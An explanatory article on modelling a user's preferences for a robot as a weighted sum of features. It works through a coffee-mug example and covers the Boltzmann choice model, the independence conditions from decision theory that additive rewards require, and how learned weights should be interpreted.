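# Weighted-sum rewards in robot decision-making: learning how much a user cares about each feature

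## What does it mean to write a robot's reward as a weighted sum of features?

A reward function assigns a number to a robot's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. A robot with a reward function and a model of its surroundings can search for the behaviour with the highest number. A linear reward is a simple kind of reward function that multiplies each of a few measurements of the behaviour (the features) by a number (its weight) and adds up the results. When the robot must suit a particular person, the designer usually chooses the features in advance, and the robot estimates the weights from what the person does, such as demonstrating the task, pushing the robot's arm or saying which of two motions looks better.

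Learning the weights makes sense because people cannot easily write them down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as the example. Most drivers want to arrive soon and keep their distance from other cars, but few could say how many metres of distance they would give up to save a minute.

### From states to a single number

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the mug, the position of the laptop. A trajectory, ξ for short, is the whole course of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A feature, φ_i, is a number that a program computes from a state or a trajectory and that measures one aspect of the behaviour. In one of the tasks that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, set their robot, an arm carries a cup of coffee over a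 cluttered table, and four features matter: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. With a weight w_i for each feature, the linear reward is

R(ξ) = w_1 φ_1(ξ) + w_2 φ_2(ξ) + … + w_n φ_n(ξ) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(ξ)

A feature's weight determines how it trades off against the other features, and this tradeoff depends on each feature's units and range.

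There is often a second sum inside this one. Merker and colleagues start from the reward of a single state, Σ_i w_i φ_i(s), and add up these rewards over all the states of the trajectory, 21 of them in their simulations. Because the weights stay the same from one step to the next, the order of the two sums does not matter:

R(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_i w_i φ_i(s_t) = Σ_i w_i [ Σ_t φ_i(s_t) ]

The bracket on the right is the trajectory's feature φ_i(ξ). The sum over features describes how a person trades one concern against another, while the sum over time steps assumes that good and bad moments accumulate and that a moment counts the same whenever it comes. Suppose that the mug's closeness to the laptop, over three steps, is 0, 0.8, 0 on one path and 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 on another. The totals are 0.8 and 0.9, so the first path comes out slightly better, even though it takes the mug almost over the keyboard.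 Somebody who fears a spill may well care about the worst moment, and on that measure the second path is much better (0.3 against 0.8). A linear reward can represent this preference too, because the weighted sum over features does not require the sum over time, although many papers use both. For example, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, mention the minimum distance to an obstacle over a trajectory as a possible feature.

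### Linear and additive rewards

A weighted-sum reward is linear in its weights, but its features can have any shape. In the driving simulation of Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, the feature for keeping speed is −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed, so the penalty grows with the square of the deviation. The feature for avoiding collisions is a bell-shaped penalty that is worst where the two cars coincide. The reward is still linear because the designers fixed these features beforehand and left only the weights to learn.

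Additive rewards are a wider class than linear rewards. They have the form f_0 + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n), where each x_j is one attribute of the behaviour, such as its duration, and each f_j may be any curve. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) uses this form for rewards, under its statistical name, generalized additive model, and treats the linear model as a special case. Suppose a user doesn't mind the first ten seconds of delay but minds each later second more than the one before. A robot with an additive reward can learn this curve from the user. If the reward is linear, the designer has to guess the curve and build it into the time feature, because a feature that only counts seconds can't capture it. In an additive reward, and in a linear one with one feature per attribute, no attribute can change the effect of another.

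Dennler and colleagues call the linear form a reasonable assumption because the features can be arbitrarily complex. That is correct, but with no limit on the features, any reward function is linear, because a person's entire reward function can be treated as a single feature with a weight of 1. The assumption therefore restricts the reward only when the list of features is fixed, and somebody usually has to write that list before the robot meets its user.

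### One mug and three people

A robot carrying coffee past a laptop is a standard example in this literature. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person corrects a robot arm by hand, trading off the length of its path, the height of the coffee above the table and the distance from the person's body. A version with fewer features is enough to show the arithmetic.

A robot can carry a mug along one of three paths. Each path has three scores from 0 to 1, for how long it takes, how much it exposes the laptop to a spill, and how close it comes to the person. The scores are costs (rewards with the sign reversed), so lower is better and all the weights are positive. Path A is quick and passes over the laptop. Path B goes around the laptop but comes near the person. Path C is slow and stays away from both. The user's weights are listed in the order time, laptop, person.

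| Path | Time | Laptop | Person | Ana (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | Ben (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Cai (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | **0.35** | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.29** | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | **0.22** |

Ana's cost for path B, for example, is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.29, the lowest in her column, so she chooses B. Ben chooses A and Cai chooses C. The robot measures the same features for all three people, and only their weights differ. Ana would accept an extra 0.2 on the time scale to reduce her laptop's exposure by 0.1, while Ben would accept less than an extra 0.03 for the same reduction.

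*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) treats the planner as a function that takes in weights and returns the best path for them. It defines regret as the reward that a person loses, by her true weights, when the planner uses other weights. A robot that uses Ben's weights to serve Ana takes path A, which has a penalty of 0.63 under her weights, compared with 0.29 for her best path, so her regret is 0.34. Averaging the weights does not solve the problem. The mean of the three sets is about (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), and under it path B is best. Path B is ideal for Ana, but its penalty for Ben is 0.14 higher than that of his best path, and Cai ranks it last.

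### Choices that are only roughly consistent

People do not pick their best option every time, so the robot needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use as a common description of many kinds of human feedback. The probability that a person picks option ξ from a set of options is

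P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β R(ξ′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option in the set. The number β expresses how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows without limit only the best ones keep any probability. With β = 10 and reward equal to minus the cost, Ana takes path B about 65% of the time, C about 32% and A about 2%. If she sees only two paths, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability depends on the difference between the two rewards. She then prefers B to A 97% of the time, but B to C, which is a closer call, only 67%.

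Jeon and colleagues apply the formula well beyond explicit questions. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Switching the robot off is also a choice, between pressing the button and letting the robot continue. In each case, the robot can use Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the weights that would make it likely. The result is a posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible weights given the person's input.

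Jeon and colleagues derive the model as the distribution with the fewest extra assumptions for a person who, on average, comes within some fixed margin of the best reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. One axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. The paper limits this justification to cases where that property is appropriate, such as when the actions are independent of one another.

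Robot paths often fail that test. Adding a fourth path that differs from B by a centimetre and has the same reward for Ana raises the predicted chance that she takes B or the new path from 65% to 79%, and lowers the chance of C to 20%, although nothing she cares about has changed. The Boltzmann model is better seen as a useful approximation than as a finding about people. It is also a separate assumption from the linear reward, so either can be wrong on its own.

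### Why robot designers like the weighted sum

Probably the most important reason to use a weighted sum is that it needs less data. The mug example has three weights, but since doubling all of them changes nobody's ranking, the robot only has to learn two numbers. Rewards with less structure need far more data, an amount that *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* calls "tremendous". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a nonlinear reward can take any shape, so learning one may mean searching through a very large number of parameters. In one of the survey's examples, a method that built new nonlinear features clearly outperformed a linear reward on the original ones. But a household robot learns from one person, who will perhaps answer ten or twenty questions before losing patience.

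Each answer is also easy to use. If Ana prefers B to A and makes no mistakes, her weights must satisfy

0.4 w_time + 0.2 w_person ≤ 0.8 w_laptop

which is a flat cut through the space of possible weights. Every further answer makes another flat cut, and, as Wilde and colleagues point out, the region that remains is always convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. For answers with noise, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, worked with a log-concave distribution over the possible rewards, which has a single peak, and proved a bound on the number of rounds that their method needs to converge. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, are frank that their own method depends on geometry of this sort and would make no sense without a linear reward. This is a good reason for a designer to want linearity.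 It is no evidence that people's preferences have that form.

Planning also gets simpler, because the robot can compute the scores of paths A, B and C once and change only the weights for each new user. Shi and Knox mention a more elaborate version, successor features, which store the features that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is expected to accumulate. The robot can then re-evaluate the policy under new weights without relearning it.

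Finally, people can read the weights. Ana could look at (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), see that the robot gives her laptop the most weight, and object if that is wrong. Katz and colleagues kept this advantage in mind when they added a feature learned by a neural network, so they left the hand-written features in the model. The arguments for a linear reward are not new. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already used one to handle very large state spaces.

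### The working assumption in 2026

There are alternatives to the weighted sum. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a method that models the reward over whole trajectories without a fixed set of features, to capture preferences that such a set might miss. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes reward models that take in a learned vector for each user, though the simulated users still differ in how much weight they place on each feature.

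Much current work on personal robots still starts from the plain sum. Merker and colleagues used it in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and again in a newer paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*. The newer paper reports a study with 12 participants on the coffee task. The researchers told participants what the robot should aim for (an upright mug, carried low over the table and well clear of both the laptop and the person) and showed them three trajectories that scored well under the researchers' own reward. Each participant then answered ten "which of these two?" questions for each of two tasks, under each of four versions of the method. The researchers scored the robot by how well its preferred trajectories did under their reward. Since that reward was a weighted sum, the study measures how well a robot can recover weights of this kind. It does not test whether the participants' own tastes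 would have followed a weighted sum.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) is more critical of the usual set-up, specifically its features. Its robot adds, broadens and removes features when a person complains in ordinary language, but it still weights the resulting features and picks the trajectory with the highest sum.

### Assumptions behind the sum

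The mug example relies on several simplifying assumptions. One is that features don't interact in the user's preferences, so passing over the laptop is equally bad whatever the other scores are. If Ana minds a slow trip only when the robot is also standing close to her, no fixed pair of weights on time and closeness will describe her preferences.

It also assumes that the robot can tell the features apart in what it observes. Suppose the robot had offered only paths A and C. Ana and Cai would both have chosen C, Ana to protect her laptop and Cai mainly to keep the robot at a distance, and the robot could not have told their preferences apart. Writers sometimes use "feature independence" both for this condition and for the absence of interactions, but the two are largely separate. Interactions depend on what a person values, while the problem with A and C comes from which paths the robot showed,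 so even a person with perfectly additive preferences can give answers that leave her weights unknown.

The list of features also has to be complete. None of the three scores measures whether the mug tilts, so no choice of weights can make up for that omission.

The last assumption is that the planner can reach the compromise the person wants by maximising a weighted sum. This can fail even when the features are right and the robot can use any weights. A path may be a sensible compromise between A and C, better than each in some respect, and still score lower than one or the other under every set of weights.

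## What must hold of a person's preferences for a weighted sum to represent them?

The mug example gave Ana, Ben and Cai weights, but a real person may have none. Even if she ranks every path consistently, there may be no sum of features that reproduces her ranking. Between the late 1950s and the 1970s, economists and psychologists worked out which rankings a sum can reproduce. Their results are representation theorems, which list conditions on a person's choices that hold exactly when a function of a certain form matches those choices. These theorems are about additive rewards. A linear reward requires the same conditions and also the right curve for each feature.

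### Choices between certain outcomes

Suppose Ana compares paths by how long they take and how far they stay from the laptop and from her. When two paths both stay a metre from her, she prefers a 20-second path that stays 30 cm from the laptop to a 12-second path that stays 10 cm from it. If her preferences are additive, she must make the same choice when both paths pass 20 cm from her, because the term for distance from her adds the same amount to both totals.

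This property is preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ranking of options that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the level of the rest. Write x and y for two settings of the group, z and z′ for two settings of the other attributes, and ≿ for "at least as good as". Then

(x, z) ≿ (y, z) implies (x, z′) ≿ (y, z′)

If this holds for every possible group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

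The attributes must be checked together as well as one at a time. Ana may always prefer shorter paths and more distance from the laptop, but become impatient when the robot is close to her and then choose the 12-second path. Time and laptop distance each pass the test alone, but the pair fails because the trade-off she accepts between them depends on how close the robot is to her.

With three or more attributes, an additive reward exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer, in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021), trace this theorem to the economist Gerard Debreu and to Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), Debreu treats additivity as one of three problems about measuring utility and solves all three with the same geometric description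 of three families of parallel straight lines in a plane.

The theorem also needs some technical conditions. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot) presents the version from *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971). The person must be able to rank all the options without cycles, and at least three attributes must matter to her. Restricted solvability requires the attributes to be fine-grained enough for exact matches. For example, if a path is better than some alternative when it stays 30 cm from the laptop and worse when it stays 10 cm away, then some distance in between must make the two equally good. The Archimedean condition requires that equal steps of improvement, however small, add up to any larger improvement after finitely many steps.

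These conditions exclude some real attitudes. If a person would accept any delay to avoid the slightest extra chance of contact, no time saving exactly offsets an added chance of contact, so solvability fails. No additive reward can represent that person's preferences over a continuous range of paths, although one with a very large weight on contact can represent them over a short list. Debreu's version replaces solvability with continuity assumptions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalised Debreu's theorem but argued that the approach of Krantz and colleagues is better.

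### Why two attributes need an extra condition

If there are only two attributes, the only groups to check are the single attributes, and preferential independence becomes too weak to guarantee a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot add the Thomsen condition, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose Ana is indifferent between

- 10 seconds at 20 cm from the laptop, and 15 seconds at 30 cm;
- 15 seconds at 35 cm, and 8 seconds at 20 cm.

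Then she must also be indifferent between 10 seconds at 35 cm and 8 seconds at 30 cm. Each of the first two indifferences gives an equation between sums. When the two equations are added, the terms for 15 seconds and 20 cm appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third indifference.

A robot often chooses from a short list of paths, where exact indifference is rare and the Thomsen condition has nothing to work on. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options that shows what can go wrong. Here it is with three speeds and three routes, where 1 is the best option and 9 the worst:

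| | Along the wall | Past the table | Past the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Slow | 6 | 7 | 9 |

No sum fits these preferences, even though both attributes are preferentially independent. The person prefers faster speeds on every route, and prefers the wall to the table and the table to the desk at every speed. They also prefer medium/wall (2) to fast/table (3), and slow/table (7) to medium/desk (8). If a sum fit, adding these two inequalities and cancelling the terms for "medium" and "table" would give slow/wall > fast/desk. But the table ranks fast/desk 4th and slow/wall 6th.

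The exact condition for finite lists is an endless series of checks on longer and longer sets of comparisons, and no fixed number of these checks is enough for lists of every size. Any particular list is much easier to test, because each preference is a linear inequality between unknown numbers, and a standard linear program can determine whether any numbers satisfy all the inequalities.

### From an additive reward to a linear one

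The proof of the theorem also shows how to find the curves by measuring one attribute against another. Suppose Ana will accept a 15-second path instead of a 10-second one if the robot keeps 24 cm from the laptop instead of 20. Starting from 24 cm, she wants 30 cm in return for the same extra delay, and starting from 30 cm, she wants 40. The three gains in distance have equal value to her because each makes up for the same five-second delay. If 20 cm has value 0 and 24 cm has value 1, then 30 cm has value 2 and 40 cm has value 3.

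Ana's preferences may be additive, but a reward that is linear in distance still misrepresents them. The three gains are 4, 6 and 10 cm. A weight that is right for the 4 cm gain makes the 10 cm gain count two and a half times too much, so the robot will make long detours for distance that Ana hardly values. No other weight fixes this, because any weight gives every centimetre the same value.

Few analysts build their curves with such careful matching. They usually ask a shortcut question, such as which level of an attribute is halfway between the worst and the best. Smith and Dyer show that this can fail even when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. In their example, a person values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is health from 0.2 to 1, l is the number of years and u(c) is a positive number that rises with yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into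 a sum that ranks lives correctly, with ln q as the curve for health. On that curve, the halfway point between 0.2 and 1 is about 0.447. But the person would naturally answer 0.6, because moving from 0.2 to 0.6 improves the life as much as moving from 0.6 to 1. An analyst who builds the curves from such answers will add up q, √l and u(c), which can rank lives in the wrong order.

The shortcut works if the attributes also satisfy difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same amount at every level of the others. The example fails this condition because better health is worth more to somebody who will live longer. Not everybody accepts that such amounts mean anything. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that if somebody asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant.

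Designers who use the Boltzmann choice model commit to one side of this dispute, because in that model the size of a difference in reward determines how reliably the person chooses the better path. Suppose two paths differ only in time. If the reward is a sum, Ana should pick the quicker path equally often wherever the laptop is. Preferential independence guarantees only that she favours the same path wherever the laptop is. Taking the logarithm of the reward would preserve her ranking of the paths but change how often the model predicts she will choose each one. Fitting a linear reward with the Boltzmann model therefore assumes something close to difference independence, whether or not the designer intended this.

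### Choices under risk

A robot that plans under uncertainty compares lotteries (lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities) by their expected reward. The reward therefore has to match the person's preferences between lotteries as well as her ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen.

For preferences over lotteries, the condition for a sum is additive independence, which means that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries in which each attribute, taken alone, has the same probabilities. *A Study of Independence in Multivariate Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1969) investigates independence conditions for preferences over probability distributions. The lecture slides *Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, 2014) sketch a proof that additive independence is necessary and sufficient for a sum to represent the person's preferences.

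One direction is immediate. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of these depends only on the probabilities of one attribute. For the other direction, take two attributes and choose any reference outcome (a, b). An even lottery between (x, y) and (a, b) has the same single-attribute probabilities as an even lottery between (x, b) and (a, y). If the person is indifferent between them, their expected values are equal, so

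½ u(x, y) + ½ u(a, b) = ½ u(x, b) + ½ u(a, y)

and therefore

u(x, y) = u(x, b) + u(a, y) − u(a, b)

Since a and b are fixed, the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on x, a term that depends only on y, and a constant.

Suppose a robot carries a mug that is either full or empty, and holds it either level or tilted. Ana minds only one of the four combinations, a full mug held tilted, because it spills coffee. Since tilt matters to her only when the mug is full, a weighted sum of fullness and tilt can't represent her preferences.

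| | Level | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | −10 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

One lottery gives Ana (full, level) or (empty, tilted) with equal probability, and another gives her (full, tilted) or (empty, level) with equal probability. In both, the mug is full half the time and tilted half the time, so any reward that adds a "full" term to a "tilted" term gives them the same expected value, whatever weights or curves it uses. But Ana never loses anything in the first lottery, while in the second she gets a spill half the time, for an expected reward of −5, so no such reward can represent her preferences.

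Ana's preferences about the mug violate independence even when there is no risk. She doesn't care about tilt when the mug is empty but cares a great deal when it is full, so her ranking of level and tilted depends on the contents. With slightly different numbers, her preferences would satisfy one kind of independence but not the other. Suppose a full, level mug and an empty, tilted one are each worth −1 to her, while a full, tilted mug is still −10 and an empty, level one is 0. Now she always prefers empty to full and level to tilted. A robot could represent her ranking of the four outcomes by a sum with values 0, −1, −1 and −2, and it would predict all her choices between certain outcomes.

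The sum goes wrong when the robot has to choose between gambles. It gives an even chance of (full, tilted) or (empty, level) an expected reward of −1, the same as carrying a full mug level for certain, but by Ana's own values the gamble is worth −5. A ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine how much worse one outcome is than another, and expected reward depends on those differences. Additive independence is therefore the stricter condition, and a robot that has learned only from guaranteed outcomes can match its user's ranking of them perfectly and still take risks she would refuse.

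### What remains under weaker independence

Many people's preferences will violate additive independence but satisfy a weaker condition, which *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1971) named utility independence. A group of attributes is utility independent of the rest if the person's ranking of lotteries over that group doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the rest. This condition covers only lotteries that hold the other attributes fixed, whereas additive independence also covers lotteries in which several attributes vary together, such as the mug lotteries.

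If every group of attributes is utility independent, the reward has one of two forms. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, state the result, using Keeney and Raiffa as their source. Scale the overall reward u and each single-attribute reward u_i to run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Then either u is the sum of the terms k_i u_i, or

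1 + k u = (1 + k k_1 u_1)(1 + k k_2 u_2) … (1 + k k_n u_n)

where k_i is the reward when attribute i is at its best and all the others are at their worst. Setting every attribute to its best level gives 1 + k = (1 + k k_1) … (1 + k k_n), which determines k. With two attributes the formula becomes

u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + k k_1 k_2 u_1 u_2

which is a weighted sum with one extra term for the interaction. When k = 0 the extra term vanishes.

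The second mug fits this form. On the new scale, (full, tilted) is 0, (empty, level) is 1, and the other two outcomes are 0.9, so k_1 and k_2 are both 0.9 and k is about −0.99. Emptying the mug or holding it level gives Ana 90% of what she wants, but doing both gives her 100% rather than 180%. *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls such attributes substitutes and gives the example of two outings on the same day of a holiday. When k is positive, the attributes are complements, like a flight and a hotel room for the same date.

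The multiplicative form has only one more number to learn than the weighted sum. With n attributes, a sum has n − 1 free weights because the k_i must add up to 1, and the multiplicative form drops that restriction. If single attributes are utility independent but groups of them are not, the reward may need a separate constant for every attribute and every group of attributes, which makes 15 constants for four attributes.

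Without additivity, the robot also loses a useful shortcut for comparing plans. If the reward is a sum, a plan that does at least as well as another on the expected value of every term is at least as good overall. Ha and Haddawy show that this can fail when the reward is a product of two scores between 0 and 1. Suppose one plan yields the scores (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another yields each of these a quarter of the time and (1/3, 1/3) the other half. The first plan has the higher average on both scores, 1/2 against 5/12, but its product is always zero, while the second plan's product averages 1/18. They also prove that the shortcut still works if the attributes vary independently of one another in the outcomes of each plan. This independence is a property of the plans, so it can hold even when the person's preferences are far from additive.

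### Additivity depends on the features

It takes one more feature to repair the first mug. Let the feature be 1 when the mug is both full and tilted and 0 otherwise, which is the product of the two original features. The reward

R = −10 × (full × tilted)

is linear, with a weight of zero on "full" and on "tilted", and it gets all four outcomes and every lottery right. Ana's preferences are the same as before. They are not additive in contents and tilt, but they are additive in a list of features that includes the product. So it makes little sense to ask whether a person's preferences are additive without saying in which features.

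Decision analysts often respond to failures of independence by choosing different attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the diner's ranking of wines depends on the dish. They report that many authors blame nearly all such failures on a poor choice of attributes. For Ana, it might be better to replace contents and tilt with a single attribute, the amount of coffee likely to spill.

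None of this helps a robot whose features are already fixed. A designer could add the product of every pair of features in advance, but that adds 6 weights for four features and 45 for ten, and it still leaves out interactions among three features. Models with generalized additive independence, in which each term may depend on a small group of attributes, are more compact.

The theorems above assume that every combination of attribute levels is possible. Adding a product feature violates this assumption because the product's value follows from the other two features. For example, no mug is empty, level, and also full-and-tilted. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that results for partial sets of combinations are hard to obtain. The analyst can also no longer check independence by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed.

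### Adding up over time

Many robot rewards also add up the rewards of single time steps, and this second sum needs its own justification. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that the same theorems can't be applied by treating time steps as attributes. Each step in a trajectory has to start where the previous one ended, so not every first step can be followed by every second step. They therefore needed stronger axioms.

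They start from the standard axioms of expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced for choices between lotteries. For a person who satisfies them, every trajectory has a number and she prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, but the numbers of different trajectories need have nothing to do with one another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then add memorylessness: when a person compares two ways of continuing from a state, it doesn't matter how the robot got there. Surprisingly, this isn't enough for a sum of rewards. It gives

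u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

where t is a single step, τ is the rest of the trajectory, r(t) is the reward for the step, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies everything that comes later.

Suppose Ana assigns a penalty of 10 to a spill, but only 5 to another spill once she has to wipe the table anyway. She always prefers no further spill, so her preferences about the future never reverse, and memorylessness holds with m = 0.5 for the step with the first spill. Consider two gambles on a journey with one risky moment early and another late. In the first, the robot spills at both moments or at neither, with equal chances, for an average penalty of 7.5. In the second, it spills exactly once, early or late with equal chances, for an average penalty of 10. Ana prefers the first gamble. But an early spill has a 50% chance in both gambles, and so does a late one, so a plain sum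 over time gives the gambles the same value, as in the mug problem but with moments in place of attributes.

The additivity axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rules this out. It applies to gambles in which, with probability p, the robot makes some opening moves and then continues in one of two ways, and otherwise something unrelated happens. The person may have to give up a better continuation to get a better unrelated outcome. The axiom requires her choice to stay the same if the robot makes different opening moves that end in the same state. The opening moves therefore can't change which continuation she prefers or how strongly she prefers it. Under the axiom, m(t) is 1 for every step, and the reward is a plain sum.

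In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use a single axiom that also covers discounting. They call it temporal γ-indifference, where γ is the discount on everything after a step. In the simplest case, γ = 1, an extra step is added to the start of one of two equally likely histories, and the person must not care which history gets it. Ana does care, because if the extra step is an early spill, she would rather put it before the history that already contains a late spill. Bowling and colleagues prove that, together with the standard axioms, the γ = 1 case is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity. When γ is below 1, the importance of everything after the step is multiplied by γ.

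Preferences based on some common features violate even memorylessness. Suppose Ana judges a path by its minimum clearance, the closest the robot comes to her. Halfway along, the robot can either finish quickly, passing 10 cm from her, or finish slowly, passing 40 cm from her. If it has stayed at least 50 cm away so far, she prefers the slow finish. If it has already passed within 5 cm, the quick finish won't reduce the minimum clearance, so she prefers the quick one. Peak jerk, the sharpest change in acceleration during a motion, causes the same problem.

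The usual remedy is to put more of the past into the state. If the state records the smallest clearance so far, the reward for each step can be the change in that record, which is zero or negative. These changes add up to the final minimum minus the starting value, so the sum captures the smallest clearance exactly. For the spills, the state only has to record whether the table is already wet. Bowling and colleagues note that this works for any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms, if each step's reward is the change in the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, so a robot with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

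A robot that plans by scoring complete trajectories does not need additivity over time, since it can treat minimum clearance as a feature like any other. Additivity matters for methods that build a plan one step at a time, including most reinforcement learning.

### How to test independence by asking questions

Smith and Dyer recommend checking whether the tradeoff between two attributes depends on the levels of the others, and whether the improvement from changing one attribute depends on the levels of the rest. To check the tradeoff, an analyst could ask Ana how many extra seconds she would accept to move the mug from 10 cm to 30 cm from the laptop, first with the robot a metre from her and then with it at 20 cm. If she says eight seconds and then two, a sum of these attributes can't represent her preferences. Under the technical conditions, the analyst can pair one attribute with each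 of the others instead of testing every group, so four attributes take three such tests.

The mug lotteries provide a test for choices involving risk. The analyst picks two attributes and a good and a bad level of each, then asks whether Ana would prefer an even chance of (good, good) or (bad, bad), or an even chance of (good, bad) or (bad, good). Any clear preference rules out additive independence. If the attributes are mutually utility independent, a second test covers all of them at once. For each attribute, the analyst describes an outcome with that attribute at its best and the rest at their worst, and asks what chance of getting the best of everything, with the worst of everything as the alternative, would be equally good. The answers are the constants k_i, which should add up to 1 but add up to 1.8 for the second mug.

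People find these questions hard, especially when they must give exact probabilities. Boutilier suggests asking only whether the person prefers an outcome to a particular gamble, which is easier to answer but yields less information. His slides also list ways the wording can change the answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble. When the same options were described by the number of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An analyst who describes two lotteries in different terms may therefore find a preference that comes from the description.

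Even more simply, a household robot can look for contradictions in the choices its user makes anyway. It can show her two paths, change a feature they share, and show her the pair again to see whether her choice reverses. But a reversal may also come from noise in her choices. In the mug example, with β = 10, Ana chooses B over C only 67% of the time, so if the robot asks her the same question twice, her answers will disagree about 44% of the time. For A and B, where she is 97% reliable, they will disagree about 6% of the time. A reversal is good evidence of an interaction only when the original choice was clear-cut, so the robot should test independence with pairs in which its user clearly prefers one path.

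## What does a weight measure?

Even if Ana's preferences pass all these tests, her weights are easy to misread because they depend on how the designer scaled the features. In the mug example, she had a weight of 0.6 on her laptop's exposure and 0.3 on time. These weights only give the rate at which she would trade a certain amount of one for a certain amount of the other, and the scaling sets those amounts, so the weights don't show that she cares twice as much about her laptop as about her time.

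### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose features i and j change by Δφ_i and Δφ_j while everything else stays the same. The total reward is unchanged if

w_i Δφ_i + w_j Δφ_j = 0, or Δφ_j = −(w_i / w_j) Δφ_i

The ratio w_i / w_j is the amount of feature j that the person will give up for one unit of feature i. Ana's ratio of laptop to time is 2, so she accepts an extra 0.2 on the time scale for 0.1 less exposure. If that scale runs from 0 to 60 seconds, she will wait 12 more seconds. Ben, whose laptop and time weights are 0.2 and 0.7, will wait less than two seconds for the same reduction.

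Holding everything else the same matters when features overlap. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Damage to the car counts under both, so neither weight alone gives the full penalty for a collision.

### Units and ranges

If the designer records time in seconds instead of on a scale from 0 to 1, Ana's weight on time has to fall from 0.3 to 0.005 for the robot to make the same choices. Similarly, a reward of 2 for each metre of distance from the laptop is the same as 0.02 for each centimetre.

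Putting every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 does not remove the problem, because the designer still has to decide which values count as 0 and 1. Suppose the designer expects some errands to take three minutes and extends the time scale to 180 seconds. Paths A, B and C still take 12, 36 and 60 seconds, but their time scores fall to a third of their old values, so Ana's weight on time has to triple to keep her trade-offs the same. Her weights become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, or about (0.56, 0.38, 0.06) after dividing by their total. Time now has the largest weight, although Ana would still wait 12 seconds to reduce the laptop's exposure by 0.1 and would still choose path B.

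If the designer stretches the scale but keeps the old weights, the robot's behaviour changes. Path B now has a cost of 0.17 and path C a cost of 0.16, so the robot takes C, the slowest path, which Ana likes less than B.

### The canonical form and swing weighting

Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes the canonical form in which decision analysts usually write additive rewards. Each attribute's function u_i runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Without these rules, the same reward has many decompositions, because adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. In the canonical form, w_i is the gain in reward from moving attribute i from its worst level to its best while the others stay fixed. Ana's weight of 0.6 means that going from the highest risk to her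 laptop to no risk raises the reward by 60% of the difference between the worst possible outcome and the best.

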